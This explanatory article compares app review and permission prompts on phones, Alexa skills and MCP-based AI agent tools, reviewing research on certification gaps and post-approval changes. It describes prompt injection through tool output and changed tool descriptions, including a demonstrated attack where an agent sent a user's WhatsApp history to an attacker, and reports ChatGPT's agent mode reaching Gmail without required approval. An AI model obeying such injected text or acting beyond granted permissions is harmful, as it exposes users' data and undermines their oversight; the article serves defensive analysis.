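# App review and permission prompts on phones and voice assistants, and what they teach about limiting the tools of AI agents

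## How phones, voice assistants and AI agents admit outside software

Platforms usually control outside software through app review and permission prompts. In app review, the company that runs the platform examines a program before offering it to users. With a permission prompt, the user decides whether the program may access something specific, such as the phone's location or address book. Apple has reviewed phone apps since it opened its App Store in 2008. Google's store opened the same year with permissions alone, and Google did not announce that it was reviewing apps before publication until 2015. Amazon uses both methods for outside programs on its voice assistant, Alexa, and the companies that make AI agents now rely on them too.

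An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act for a user. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, use the term for any system in which a language model works with ordinary software to call and run external tools. A tool is an outside function or data source, such as a calendar, a search engine or a restaurant's booking system. Vendors bundle tools into packages called plug-ins, connectors or apps. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads when a task needs it. Agent skills are unrelated to Alexa skills, Amazon's name for voice apps. A voice app is a third-party program that people use through a voice assistant. Google called its voice apps actions.

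A user grants an install-time permission once, when installing the program. A program requests a runtime permission while it is in use. Under the common rule of ask on first use, the system prompts once for each program and resource and then reuses the answer. The scope of a grant is the set of data and actions it covers. Least privilege is the principle that a program gets only the access its task needs. Approval fatigue is the tendency of people to attend less to prompts as the prompts become more frequent. Some agent makers therefore offer automatic review, in which a model or classifier answers permission requests in the user's place.

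Underneath the shared vocabulary the three systems work quite differently. A small errand brings this out: a table for two, Friday at seven.

### The phone app

The user alone chooses a restaurant app from those in the store and installs it. The store already has a copy of the finished program, which its reviewers can scan, run and watch. The app runs on the user's phone, inside limits that the operating system enforces. When the app tries to read the phone's location to list nearby restaurants, the operating system shows a permission prompt. If the user declines, the app gets no coordinates, whatever its code attempts. The user then taps a restaurant and a time, reads the details on the screen and presses a button to confirm.

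Even here, the app sends the booking to a server that the developer controls, and the store cannot read the code on that server. But any access to the phone's sensors and files has to go through the app, which the store has examined.

### The Alexa skill

Suppose a developer has made an Alexa skill named Table Finder. Amazon's *Understand Custom Skills* lists the parts. The invocation name, "Table Finder", is what the user says to reach the skill. An intent is an action the skill can perform, here booking a table. Slots hold the details of the request, such as the number of guests, the day and the time. The developer also supplies sample utterances, the phrases people are likely to use, and maps each to an intent. This mapping, called the interaction model, does the job that buttons and menus do on a phone. The back end runs on the developer's server and carries out the request.

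The user says, "Alexa, ask Table Finder for a table for two on Friday at seven." The speaker streams the audio to Amazon's cloud, where software turns it into text, matches it to the booking intent and fills the slots for party size, day and time. Amazon sends the result to the developer's back end as a structured request. The back end looks for a free table and returns a sentence, which Alexa reads aloud. If the user forgot to name a day, the back end can return a question, and Alexa listens for the answer. The developer never gets the recording. *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues) reports that the developer also sees the user only as an identifier, which differs from one skill to the next.

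The platform handles every exchange but has less information about the program than a phone store does. Before listing an Alexa skill, Amazon puts it through certification, the platform's check of a third-party program. According to Lentzsch and colleagues, certification covers the intents and sample utterances, the basic functions, the invocation name, the link to a privacy policy where one is necessary, and whether an outside server rejects requests without an approved signature. Their list does not include the back end's code. *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, by Cheng, Wilson and colleagues, describes this code as a black box for certification. Reviewers can talk to the skill and note its replies, but they cannot read the code that produces them, and the developer can change that code afterwards without a new review.

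The user sees even less. Cheng and colleagues note that a user can enable and start an Alexa skill by saying "open" and its name, without looking at its description, ratings or privacy policy. Several skills may share a name, in which case Alexa picks among them by popularity and other factors. Google's assistant had no enabling step.

Amazon's *Configure Permissions for Customer Information in Your Skill* lists seven permissions, including those for the customer's name, email address, phone number and location. Users have to grant them on another device, in the Alexa phone app, so developers have to plan for users who never open it. Table Finder could use the name for the reservation and the email address for a confirmation, a use that Amazon suggested to developers in 2018. It could also ask the user directly, since a slot can capture a spoken first name and the back end receives it like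 any other answer.

### The agent tool

An agent tool has a description instead of an invocation name. The description is a few lines of ordinary language about what the tool does and when to use it. A booking tool might have the description "Reserves a table at a restaurant. Use when the user wants to eat out." Its input fields would be the restaurant, date, time and number of guests, each with a type and a short explanation. A server makes the booking. Each call to it includes an access token, which shows that the agent may act on the user's account. The token is a string of characters that the booking service issues once the user has logged in and consented.

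The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for connecting AI agents to outside software. Amazon, which has adopted it for Alexa, describes it as an open standard that lets AI assistants discover and use external tools and services. The agent's side is the client and the tool's side is the server. When the client connects, it fetches the server's list of tools and adds their names, descriptions and fields to the text the model reads.

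Now the user types, "Get us a table for two near the office on Friday, around seven." The model's input includes descriptions of every connected tool, possibly dozens. The model may call a calendar tool to find out where the office is, then write a call to the booking tool with the fields filled in. The client sends the call and the token to the server, which makes the reservation and returns some text. The client adds that text to the model's input, and the model either answers the user or calls another tool.

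Two things have changed since Alexa skills. The model now decides which program runs, based on a description written by the program's developer. Each tool's output also enters the same stream of text as the user's request and every other tool's output, and an agent may act on it, whereas Alexa would only read a skill's reply aloud. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds that agents often get unrestrained access to data and tools, including ones the request does not call for, because a model can only use what it has been told about. This violates the principle of least privilege from the start.

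Reviewing an MCP server is much like reviewing a voice app. The server usually belongs to the developer, so the platform can read descriptions and fields and make test calls, but it cannot inspect the code. Some MCP servers run on the user's own computer, where the code can be examined. A reviewer can also read an agent skill's whole folder before anyone loads it.

Permission controls differ between products. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Anthropic's chatbot Claude offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". OpenAI's ChatGPT, in its ordinary chat mode, required explicit approval for every action that had a permission attached. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that the model operates in ChatGPT's agent mode, and ChatGPT accessed Gmail in that browser without the approval it needed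 in chat mode.

### How the platforms got here

The first Android phones, in 2008, listed an app's permissions on the installation screen, and the user had to accept the whole list or do without the app. Apple's phones asked for access to location while the app was running, and in 2012 iOS 6 extended these prompts to contacts, calendars and photos. Google moved requests for Android's sensitive permissions to runtime with Android 6.0 in 2015. Wu and colleagues observe that phones have largely settled on runtime permissions, but they doubt that either install-time or runtime permissions suit agents. Install-time permission requires knowing in advance what the program will need, but an agent works that out as it runs. Runtime prompts are tolerable when an app needs only a few permissions, but an agent may need many for a single request.

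Amazon opened Alexa to outside developers in June 2015. Lentzsch and colleagues had counted 90,194 different Alexa skills across seven national stores by January 2020. Google opened its assistant to voice apps in 2016 and shut down third-party conversational actions in June 2023, steering developers towards Android apps.

By then language models had begun to call outside software. OpenAI announced plug-ins for ChatGPT in March 2023. Each consisted of a short manifest and a machine-readable description of a web service, which the model used to determine when to call the service. OpenAI retired plug-ins in the spring of 2024, but the design remained in use. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it in March 2025. In 2025 Anthropic also opened a directory of connectors for Claude, and OpenAI introduced apps inside ChatGPT and then a directory for them. Anthropic introduced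 agent skills that October and released the format as an open standard in December.

Alexa is now going through the same change. In February 2025, Amazon announced Alexa+, a version built on language models. *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+* (Yoshitake, 2025) told developers that they could still create and certify skills for the original Alexa, but that new developer tools would focus on Alexa+. Developers could fill in a form to have an existing skill evaluated for use on Alexa+ by direct request. Those who talked to the newsletter Lowpass took this to mean that skills would be phased out. *Skills on Alexa+*, a help page from Aiir, which makes Alexa skills for radio stations, reports that there "currently appears to be no backwards compatibility" on upgraded devices.

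That is probably too bleak as a general description, since Amazon's Alexa+ Store still has a section for "Original Alexa Skills". The old programme is open, though Amazon is removing parts of it. Amazon's *Deprecated Features*, updated in August 2026, records the end of list skills, Amazon Pay inside skills and, that same month, automotive skills. It also recommends custom skills, the ordinary kind described above, to replace several of the discontinued types.

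The successor is the add-on. Amazon's *Alexa+ Add-ons* explains that the user makes a request in ordinary words, without an invocation phrase or brand name, and Alexa+ finds a matching service. Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) announced in July that developers could bring MCP servers to Alexa+, and that Canva, Lyft and Priceline were among the first companies due to build on them later in the year. The offer was a preview, and Amazon's *Build for Alexa+* limits it to "select partners", which is much more restrictive than the access Amazon offered in 2015.

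On Alexa+, the restaurant booking would go through a ready-made kit for common categories. Amazon's *Alexa+ Developer Docs Home* directs restaurants to this kit and keeps MCP for services that fit none of the categories. The restaurant kit has a fixed set of actions: check for a free slot, then make, change or cancel a reservation. A reviewer therefore knows beforehand what such an add-on should be able to do, whereas with MCP the developer decides which actions to include.

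### Four sources of harm

App review was invented to guard against malicious developers. Such a developer's booking tool works, but it also collects data that no restaurant needs. Wu and colleagues give the example of a travel tool that directs an agent to include passport numbers when booking domestic flights. A phone app would have to get the number from the user or from a file it has permission to read. An agent may already have it in memory and supply it without the user typing it.

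An honest developer's tool can also start to misbehave after approval if someone steals the developer's password, breaks into the server or buys the company. A change after approval is any difference between what a tool did at review and what it does now, and people who work on agent security often call a malicious one a rug pull. One defence is pinning, in which the platform records a fingerprint, or hash, of the approved version and refuses anything that does not match. Pinning covers only what the platform can see, which for a remote server includes the tool's descriptions and fields but not its code.

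The third source does not depend on a bad tool. Suppose the booking tool correctly returns a restaurant's customer reviews, and one contains an instruction for AI assistants to forward the user's latest emails to some address. This is prompt injection, text in outside content that a model wrongly follows as an instruction. A phone app would display the text and Alexa would read it out, but an agent with an email tool might obey it. Reviewing the booking tool more strictly would not help much, because the hostile text arrives later and from someone else.

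Finally, the agent can make mistakes even when nobody attacks it. It might book the wrong Friday, or treat a tool's vague request for "relevant" details as a reason to send the user's date of birth. Voice assistants had a milder version of this problem when they misheard names. Lentzsch and colleagues point out that "lincoln way", a real Alexa skill for cars, sounds exactly like an invented "lincoln weigh", so Alexa could start the wrong one. They found no substantial malicious use of such sound-alikes in the stores. An agent's mistakes can have wider effects because the model also chooses what data to send and what to do next.

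These sources can combine. For example, an attacker who has taken over a developer's server can plant a prompt injection in a tool description. Defences tend to address only some of the sources. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 research proposals for agent permissions and found that six specified no adversary. Most of the rest guarded against an agent misled by injected text or its own errors, and some of those explicitly assumed that the makers of the tools were trustworthy.

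| | Phone app | Alexa skill | Agent tool (over MCP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | On the user's phone, with a developer's server behind it | On the developer's server | Usually on the developer's server, sometimes on the user's computer |
| What the platform can inspect | The finished program, but not the server | The interaction model and spoken replies, but not the back end | Descriptions, input fields and replies to test calls, but not a remote server's code |
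| What the user sees | A store page, permission prompts and the app's own screens | Often only a spoken reply; permission requests appear in the Alexa phone app | A login and consent page, then approval prompts that vary by product and setting |
| Who decides which program runs | The user, by tapping it | The user, by naming it; Alexa chooses when names collide | The model, from the tool descriptions |
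| Where the program's output goes | To the screen | To Alexa's voice | Into the text the model reads before its next action |

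## Reviewing a tool before users can install it

A reviewer of the restaurant-booking tool can examine at most five things: the store listing, the developer's answers to the platform's questions, the developer's identity, the tool's behaviour in a trial, and its code.

The developer writes the listing, which includes the tool's name, description, icon and a link to a privacy policy. A reviewer can spot a borrowed logo or a dead link there, but the listing is still the developer's own account of the tool. The platform also asks the developer questions, such as whether the tool collects personal information or targets children. The answers determine which rules the reviewer applies, so a developer who lies or misreads a question can get an easier review. An identity check lets the platform know whom to hold responsible, but it provides no information about the tool.

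A reviewer can try out a restaurant booking tool by asking it for a table for two. This will expose a tool that does not work or that immediately asks for a passport number, but it will probably miss one that first asks at the sixth booking. The reviewer could find that condition by reading the code, but developers of voice apps and remote MCP servers do not hand over their code, and they can change it after the review.

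Outsiders can measure how much these checks catch by submitting programs that they know break the rules.

### A test with deliberate violations

Cheng and colleagues ran such a test on Amazon and Google from April 2019 to July 2020. They compiled 55 content and privacy policies, using Amazon's list as the base, and built voice apps that each broke one of them. Some apps stated a fact and closed, while others offered a story and asked for personal details in the first sentence. The researchers kept the apps short so that reviewers could easily find the violation, and five security researchers confirmed that each app broke a policy. The riskier apps played a spoken warning before the offending content, and the team removed that content once an app had passed.

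| | Submitted | Certified | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa skills, general | 115 | 115 | 100% |
| Alexa skills, children's | 119 | 119 | 100% |
| Google actions, general | 201 | 104 | 52% |
| Google actions, children's | 180 | 44 | 24% |

The Alexa total includes skills that passed only after resubmission. Amazon certified 193 of the 234 skills at first submission and rejected 41, citing policy violations in 32 cases and faults in the user interface in nine. The researchers then added a counter to the back end so that the violation appeared only after a certain number of sessions, such as five. Of the 41 rejected skills, 38 then passed at the second submission, and the other three needed three or more submissions. The first round is therefore the fairest measure of Amazon's review. Amazon rejected 18% of the skills in that round, or 14% leaving out the interface faults, which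 is still very low for skills with such obvious violations.

Google certified 148 of 381 actions. The other 233 never passed, even with the same counter trick. Its reviewers were strictest about children's content, stopping all 24 children's actions with material unsuitable for some ages. They were less reliable on data and advertising, passing five of 25 children's actions that collected personal information and six of 15 that carried advertisements. Google's record may also look slightly better than it was, because reviewers turned down some actions when the spoken warning made them look like unfinished tests. That is a reasonable ground for rejection, but it doesn't show that the reviewer recognised the violation.

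Some of the difference came from Google's submission rules. Google required a privacy policy with every action, whereas Amazon asked for one only when the developer declared that the skill collected personal data. Google also required each action's name to sound different from all others, rejected duplicate actions, and limited a developer account to 12 projects unless the developer asked for more. Amazon had no such limit and let the team publish several copies of the same skill. Google could enforce all of these rules without access to an action's back end.

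Cheng and colleagues suspect that the platforms, especially Amazon, put the size of their stores ahead of quality, and they point to programmes that paid developers more for building more skills. Stricter review may have kept Google's store smaller. In July 2020 the children's category held 3,401 Alexa skills and 114 Google actions, though Alexa's greater popularity with developers could explain much of that gap. The team tested all 114 Google actions and found one that broke policy. It also tested 755 Alexa children's skills, chosen because they had a privacy policy or poor ratings, and found 31 that broke policy and 34 that did not work.

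The researchers reported their findings to both companies. Amazon replied that it had added certification checks. Google removed the offending children's action, paid the team a bug bounty and said it would keep improving its processes.

Violations remained common in the stores afterwards. *SkillDetective* (Young, Liao and colleagues) used an automated tester to converse with 54,055 Alexa skills and 5,583 Google actions, and flagged 6,079 skills (11%) and 175 actions (3%) as potential violations. Many of these were minor. *SkillScanner* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) notes that 3,473 of the Alexa skills had broken the rule against asking users for a good rating. *Analyzing Ad Prevalence, Characteristics, and Compliance in Alexa Skills* (2025) examined 45,477 skills, found advertising or promotion in 13.6%, and flagged about 29% of the advertisements as possible violations. Many of these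 skills may predate Amazon's extra checks, so the counts are weak evidence on whether the checks worked. They do show that Amazon was not finding the violations already in its store.

### Why reviewers missed so much

Cheng and colleagues observed that reviewers normally heard fewer than three of an app's spoken responses during certification. If one of an app's thirty responses breaks a rule, a reviewer who hears three different ones has a one-in-ten chance of hearing it. In its tests on Google, the team hid the bad response among many harmless ones. It also asked for personal details indirectly, for instance with an arithmetic puzzle whose answer revealed the user's age. According to VPA Sec Lab's *Google Assistant*, a page of interim results from the same team, Google took about an hour on average to return a verdict in early 2020, and about a tenth of verdicts arrived within ten minutes.

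Short trials don't fully explain these approvals, because Amazon also certified skills that broke a rule in their first response. A second cause was that Amazon trusted what developers declared. It rejected skills when the researchers admitted a violation on its compliance form, but usually approved them when the researchers denied it. One children's skill asked for a full name and stored it in slots labelled "my_name" and "my_lastname". The skill's database later showed that a human or automated tester on Amazon's side had entered full names during certification, yet Amazon approved the skill.

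Such declarations are often wrong. Liao and colleagues looked at 126 open-source Alexa skills that collected personal data and whose developers had answered Amazon's question about whether they did. For 99 of the skills, the developer had answered no.

Verdicts also varied from one attempt to the next. Amazon first rejected a skill called "Surprising Art facts" because no skill may contain hate speech. It then rejected the same content because children's skills may not contain hate speech, and certified it on the third submission. The team also submitted 20 skills from one account in ten minutes, each breaking a different policy, and Amazon approved all 20 the same day.

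Honest developers had similar experiences. For *Voice App Developer Experiences with Alexa and Google Assistant* (2024), Seymour, Abdi and colleagues interviewed 30 developers and analysed 27 of the interviews. One developer recalled that Amazon had rejected an update over a feature that had been in the skill for two years and had passed certification "like 20 times". Another had submitted the same skill in several countries, and the French and Mexican teams objected to different things. A third had built a booking skill that relied on live availability, so it could fail review if nothing was free when the reviewer tested it. Agent tools will have this last problem more often because so many of them work on live data.

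### Names that belong to someone else

A developer's name gives users a reason to trust a program, but Amazon did little to check it. Lentzsch and colleagues opened developer accounts under the names of well-known companies and submitted skills from them. Amazon published skills under the names Microsoft, Samsung, Ring and Withings but blocked one under the name Philips as a possible trademark infringement, which suggests that the outcome depended on who did the review. Amazon's site also linked the developer's name on the fake Ring skill to real Ring products. The danger is greatest when a skill asks the user to link an account, because a user who believes that Ring made the skill has good reason to enter a Ring password.

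Invocation names, which users say to open skills, had a related weakness. In the American store, 9,948 skills, about one in six, shared an invocation name with at least one other. Eighty-one used "space facts". Lentzsch and colleagues tested pairs of skills with the same name and found that Alexa strongly favoured the one with more ratings. Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern and warned that someone could exploit it with fake reviews.

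Lentzsch and colleagues were more cautious, because the skill that Alexa opens by default will also collect more ratings. To test whether ratings affect Alexa's choice, they published two skills with the same name. Alexa opened the newer one, which requested more information from users. Twelve volunteers then rated the older skill, but Alexa still opened the newer one. The test covered only one pair of skills and twelve ratings, so fake reviews might still work on a larger scale. Either way, a reviewer who approves a second skill under an existing name may be giving it the first skill's users, and checking the new skill alone would not reveal that.

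### Breaking rules without knowing it

Many violations are mistakes. Liao and colleagues surveyed 34 Alexa developers in August 2022. Of these, 33 said they were at least somewhat aware that Amazon had policies, but only eight always read them before they started building. The developers then judged eight example skills, five of which broke a rule. Twenty-one developers recognised that a children's skill may not ask for a birthday. Thirteen knew that a skill may not ask for a five-star rating, seven that it may not offer to call emergency services, five that "the birthday" was not an acceptable invocation name, and one that a skill may not claim to predict a baby's gender. Developers also wrongly objected to the three skills that broke no rule in 21 of 102 judgements.

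The same team built SkillScanner, a program that reads a skill's source code and flags violations before the developer submits it. It found 1,328 violations in 786 of the 2,451 open-source skills it scanned from GitHub. About a third of the violations came from copied code. Some of that code came from accounts that appear to be Amazon's own, where 42 example skills contained violations that reappeared 81 times in other people's code. In one of those accounts, only one of the 20 examples that needed a privacy policy had one.

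Most of these skills never reached the store, and some were practice projects, so the numbers are weak evidence about published skills. They are more useful for showing how violations start. A platform that corrects its own templates removes a whole group of errors before review. Developers might also accept closer inspection, since 24 of the 34 thought Amazon should check their code.

### The arithmetic of trying again

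A developer whose tool fails review can usually submit it again. Suppose each review independently catches a given violation with probability p. The chance that at least one of k reviews misses it is then 1 − p^k. If p is 0.8, a developer who can submit the tool five times has a 67% chance of getting the violation through. To keep that chance below 10%, each review would have to catch about 98% of violations.

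Limiting the number of attempts can reduce the share that gets through more than improving the reviewer does. With five attempts allowed, 41% still get through after p is raised from 0.8 to 0.9, whereas 20% get through with one attempt at p = 0.8.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is often false. An automatic scanner will normally return the same result for the same file. If a scanner always catches 80% of violations and never catches the other 20%, its average catch rate is 0.8, but a developer who keeps resubmitting an unchanged tool still has only a 20% overall chance of success. Google's 233 permanent rejections may partly reflect violations that its reviewers reliably caught.

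Keeping a record of rejections also helps the reviewer, because the platform can compare new submissions with rejected ones or suspend an account after several rejections. Amazon seems to have done little of this. Cheng and colleagues used 11 developer accounts and the same templates throughout, and Amazon never asked about the developer's intentions after rejecting several submissions from one account on the same day.

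On the other hand, developers learn from each rejection what the reviewer noticed, so they can hide it better and the catch rate falls with each attempt. If pᵢ is the chance of being caught on attempt i, the chance of getting through within k attempts is 1 − p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k, with each p smaller than the last. This is roughly what happened on Alexa. Amazon caught 41 of 234 skills in the first round, but only three of those 41 in the second. At the first-round rate it would have caught about seven, and arguably more, since it had already found fault with these skills once.

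### What the agent directories check

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the rules by which they admit tools, and they ask for quite different things.

OpenAI's plug-in directory serves ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. A plug-in can contain a connection to an MCP server, agent skills or both. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the developer first verifies a personal or business identity, then uploads the package and proves control of the MCP server's domain by placing a token at an address on it. OpenAI scans the package and the server's list of tools. If the plug-in has an MCP server, the developer also supplies a test account with sample data, a video demonstration, five positive test cases and three negative ones. A positive case gives a prompt, the tools that the model should call and the right result. A negative case gives a request that the plug-in should not carry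 out. OpenAI's example is a request for a note-taking plug-in to transfer $100.

The identity check addresses the weakness that let Lentzsch and colleagues publish as Ring. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* says that publishing under an unverified name will lead to rejection. The behavioural check is a smaller improvement. It uses eight test cases, whereas Amazon's reviewers normally heard only one or two responses, but the developer writes the cases, and a counter in the back end would get past them as it got past Amazon. OpenAI says only that it may use "automated scans or manual reviews", so it's possible that no person tries anything else. It keeps a copy of the tool definitions (descriptions, input fields and labels) but has no copy of the server's code. Plug-ins that contain only agent skills need no test cases, and OpenAI scans those skills automatically.

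Developers see the scanner's findings before they submit, and OpenAI suggests pasting them into ChatGPT or Codex for advice on a fix. The developers in Liao and colleagues' survey needed this kind of feedback, but it could also help an attacker, who can revise a package until the scanner finds nothing and only then send it to a reviewer. This increases k in the formula without any formal rejection.

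Anthropic says it automatically scans each submitted connector for compliance with its policy and by default lists it as "Community". It may then move some connectors up to "Verified" review, based on their usefulness to Claude's users. In that review, people run a functional test of every tool. Focusing human effort on the most used connectors is sensible, but a rarely used connector with access to someone's email can do serious harm and may never be tested by a person. Some of the professional developers Seymour and colleagues interviewed believed that Amazon also scrutinized popular skills most closely.

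Anthropic tells users that "Verification isn't a security audit," but they may well think the label means more than it does. In a survey of 203 voice assistant owners by Cheng and colleagues, 71% of the Alexa users and 90% of the Google users said they definitely or probably trusted the company to detect inappropriate content. More than nine in ten in each group wanted bad apps rejected before publication.

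Anthropic expects a server's domain to match the service it offers but doesn't require proof of ownership. According to the same page, the open MCP Registry, a separate public catalogue of MCP servers, does require proof, through a domain-name record or a file on the site. This stops a stranger from listing a server at a company's real domain, but not at a lookalike domain that the stranger owns.

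Much of both rulebooks covers the text that developers write and the model reads, which voice platforms hardly had to consider. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid descriptions that steer the model towards one plug-in and away from others, and tell developers to avoid tool names such as "pick_me", "best" and "official". Anthropic rejects descriptions that contain hidden or encoded instructions, interfere with Claude's calls to other tools, or send Claude elsewhere for instructions on how to behave. These rules serve the same purpose as unique names on Google's assistant, since a persuasive description can capture requests meant for a competitor. Reviewers can also make this check more easily than most, because they can read the whole text.

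Both companies try to keep tools small enough for reviewers to judge. Anthropic rejects any tool that can both read and change data, and requires a separate tool for each. OpenAI bars general-purpose tools that would run operations the developer has not listed individually. The booking service would therefore need one tool to look up free tables and another to reserve a table, each with its own description.

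Developers then label each tool. The label "readOnlyHint" marks a tool that only retrieves information, and "destructiveHint" marks one that may delete, overwrite or do something irreversible. The labels still matter after review, because in Claude a tool labelled read-only can run without asking the user each time, while one labelled destructive always prompts. A false label therefore does more damage than a false answer on Amazon's form did, because it can also remove the user's chance to object. OpenAI lists mismatches between a tool's labels and its behaviour as a common reason for rejection. But some mismatches cannot be detected from outside the tool. A tool that looks up a reservation and secretly sends the customer's details to a third party returns the same answer as one that only does the lookup.

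OpenAI bans plug-ins from collecting payment-card details, health records, government identifiers and passwords, and from requesting the full conversation "just in case". A reviewer can enforce part of this by reading the input fields, and would notice a field for passport numbers in a travel tool. But the reviewer might miss the problem if the tool had a free-text field called "traveller details", which the agent could fill with a passport number.

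### What review does well

The evidence that review works is strongest for easily seen faults in honest developers' tools. Of the open-source skills that Liao and colleagues collected, 93 were also in Amazon's store. SkillScanner found that the GitHub versions of 14 had a missing privacy policy or an invalid invocation name, and all 14 had been corrected in the store. The researchers think certification may have forced the corrections, though the developers could have made them unprompted. Another four skills reached the store with faults that a reviewer would find only by reading closely: two had an incomplete privacy policy, and two health skills lacked a medical disclaimer. Amazon's review, though weak, probably still stopped many careless errors.

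Review also gives the platform a developer it can contact about problems. Liao and colleagues emailed 83 developers about violations in their code and heard from six, one of whom had already fixed the problem. A platform can expect a better response rate because it controls the listing. OpenAI requires a support contact for every plug-in, and Anthropic makes developers agree to respond promptly to security issues. Verifying developers' identities makes repeated attempts harder, since a banned developer must find another person or company to submit under.

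That control has drawbacks for developers, who may be competing with the company that reviews their work. One developer told Seymour and colleagues that Amazon delayed a skill, added a rule against one of its features and then rejected the skill. About six weeks later, the developer said, a company owned by Amazon launched a skill with the same feature. This is one developer's account, but most of the professional Alexa developers in the study also said that contacts inside Amazon could speed up certification or open extra functions, which hobbyists had little chance of getting.

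Finally, a directory lets its operator withdraw a tool from everyone who might find it there. Google removed 43 actions as soon as Young and colleagues reported them. Anthropic reserves the right to remove any software from its directories at any time and for any reason. OpenAI has a similar rule and investigates reports from users. But both companies also let users connect an agent directly to a server outside the directory, and removing a tool from the directory does not help those users.

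## Keeping an approval valid when the tool changes

A platform approves the restaurant-booking tool on Monday. On Tuesday the developer edits the program on the server, and the tool starts requesting a date of birth with every reservation. The listing and description do not change, and the tool remains approved.

If a reviewer can only send requests to a remote service and judge the replies, the approval covers only the replies given that day. Later requests go to whatever program the developer is running at that moment. A reviewer who has a copy of the program may still miss something in it, but the platform can make sure that users run the same code.

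### How phone stores handle updates

Phone stores avoid much of this problem because they deliver the program themselves. When a developer submits a new version of an app, Apple or Google reviews it before the store sends it to users. Android installs an update only if it carries the same developer's digital signature as the version already on the phone, so a stranger cannot replace the app. To prevent developers from bypassing review, Apple's guidelines forbid apps, with some exceptions, from downloading code that adds or changes features, and Google's policies bar an app from updating itself except through Google Play.

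Developers can still change a lot without review. An app may show a web page or fetch a list of offers from the developer's server, and the developer may switch on a feature that was hidden in the reviewed version. The operating system still shows a permission prompt when the changed app first tries to read the address book. A changed Alexa skill can get information without such a prompt by asking the user aloud, and a changed agent tool can request it from a model that may already have it.

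### The trip planner that asked for phone numbers

Lentzsch and colleagues showed how easily an approved Alexa skill can change. After Amazon certified their trip-planning skill, they edited its back end to ask for the user's phone number, supposedly to text the itinerary. This did not trigger a new review. A developer who changes a skill's configuration or interaction model has to repeat the whole certification, but Amazon did not require this for changes to back-end code. Amazon's check on request signatures protects the server from impostors but does not restrict what the server replies.

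The trip planner's code ran on Lambda, a service in Amazon's own cloud, but Amazon's certification process still ignored changes to it. Le, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Alexa, is the skill always safe?* that a platform can hold back changes to code it hosts until they pass certification. That would deal with skills like this one, but not with skills that run on a developer's own server.

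Certification could also have caught an early sign, an intent for phone numbers that the conversation never led to. The researchers had included it from the start because adding it later would have required a new review. Amazon can look for unused intents, but this would give only limited protection, because Le and colleagues found that an input meant for one kind of answer can often record another.

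### Amazon's tests after publication

Amazon does check skills again after certifying them. Le and colleagues discovered this when Amazon, citing its "monitoring process", removed a test skill they had changed after publication. To learn how the process worked, they published additional harmless skills, then changed the back ends to ask for personal information and logged the requests that reached their servers.

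The first three altered skills stayed in the store for seven days before Amazon removed them. Five others each asked for a different kind of personal detail in their first reply, and Amazon removed all five within about a week. Amazon's tests seemed to begin about seven days after publication and continue for about seven weeks. Because the test requests look like those of ordinary users, the team estimated this timetable from the variety of requests each day and the dates on which skills disappeared.

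These tests were more thorough than certification. They gave one common reply ten times and caught all four skills that only occasionally asked for personal information. But they missed other skills. One altered skill stayed live for several months, until the researchers took it down themselves.

Amazon also tolerated some requests that its written rules forbid. Another five altered skills asked for information relevant to their purpose without the required permission, and Amazon removed none of them. It also judged requests by relevance during certification. It rejected a skill that complimented the user and asked for a phone number, because the number had nothing to do with the skill's function, but it passed one that sent a message to the number. The trip planner might well have passed too, since it could plausibly need a phone number to text an itinerary. Checking relevance is sensible,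 but it doesn't stop a developer from asking for relevant information and intending to sell it.

The value of repeated testing depends on how often the platform tests and how much each test catches. If it tests every T days, and each test catches a harmful change with probability q, a change made at a random moment stays live for an average of

T × (1/q − 1/2) days.

When a tool is tested at regular intervals, a harmful change stays live for an average of half an interval before the first test, plus a whole interval for each test that misses it. With weekly tests that always catch the change, the average is 3.5 days. If each test has a 50% chance of catching it, the average is 10.5 days, or 10,500 sessions for a tool with 1,000 sessions a day.

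The formula assumes that the tests never stop. If Amazon's tests stop after seven weeks, a skill that changes in the eighth can stay live indefinitely. A monthly test with the same 50% success rate would catch the change after 45 days on average. That is slow, but for long-established tools it would be much better than intensive early testing that then stops.

It is hard to say how often real developers change a skill's behavior after approval. Le and colleagues reproduce a customer's complaint that a skill called The Bartender had worked properly and then started asking for a phone number. They also collected 54,587 skills from Amazon's American store in January 2023 and found 637 that asked for personal information by voice. Of these, 141 had neither a permission for it nor an evident need, though 107 of the 141 asked only for a name. Some of these skills may have asked for it from the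 beginning, so the count does not measure changes after approval.

### Tool descriptions that change after approval

A changed tool can do harm even if the agent never calls it, as the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated in April 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) warned that an MCP server could get a user's approval for a harmless tool description, then replace it with one containing hidden instructions. Six days later, the company published a working example in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025).

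The company connected Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to two MCP servers. One, which the user trusted, gave the agent access to the user's WhatsApp account. The other offered a random fact of the day. At its second launch, the fact server supplied a new tool description containing instructions for sending WhatsApp messages. The agent followed them and used the trusted WhatsApp tool to send the user's message history to an attacker's number. It didn't need to call the fact tool, because the client had already put both tools' descriptions into the model's input.

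Isolating the fact server from the rest of the computer would therefore have made no difference. A prompt when the agent calls the changed tool would not have helped either, because the agent may never call it. When the client fetches a new description, it has to compare it with the approved one before the model reads it. In the demonstration, the user did have to confirm the outgoing WhatsApp message, but the confirmation box hid most of the message.

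Invariant Labs sells security software for agents and promotes its products in both posts, which is a reason for caution about how common the problem is. There is less reason to doubt the demonstration, because the company published the tool descriptions it used and others can repeat the test. It also reported that some clients showed users a tool's description at first but did not tell them when it changed.

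In the November 2025 version of the MCP specification, a server can notify the client that its list of tools has changed, and the client can then fetch the new list. This keeps the client's list current if the server is honest, but it is a poor defence against a dishonest server, which can change its tools without sending the notice. The specification leaves it to the client whether to compare the two lists or ask the user again.

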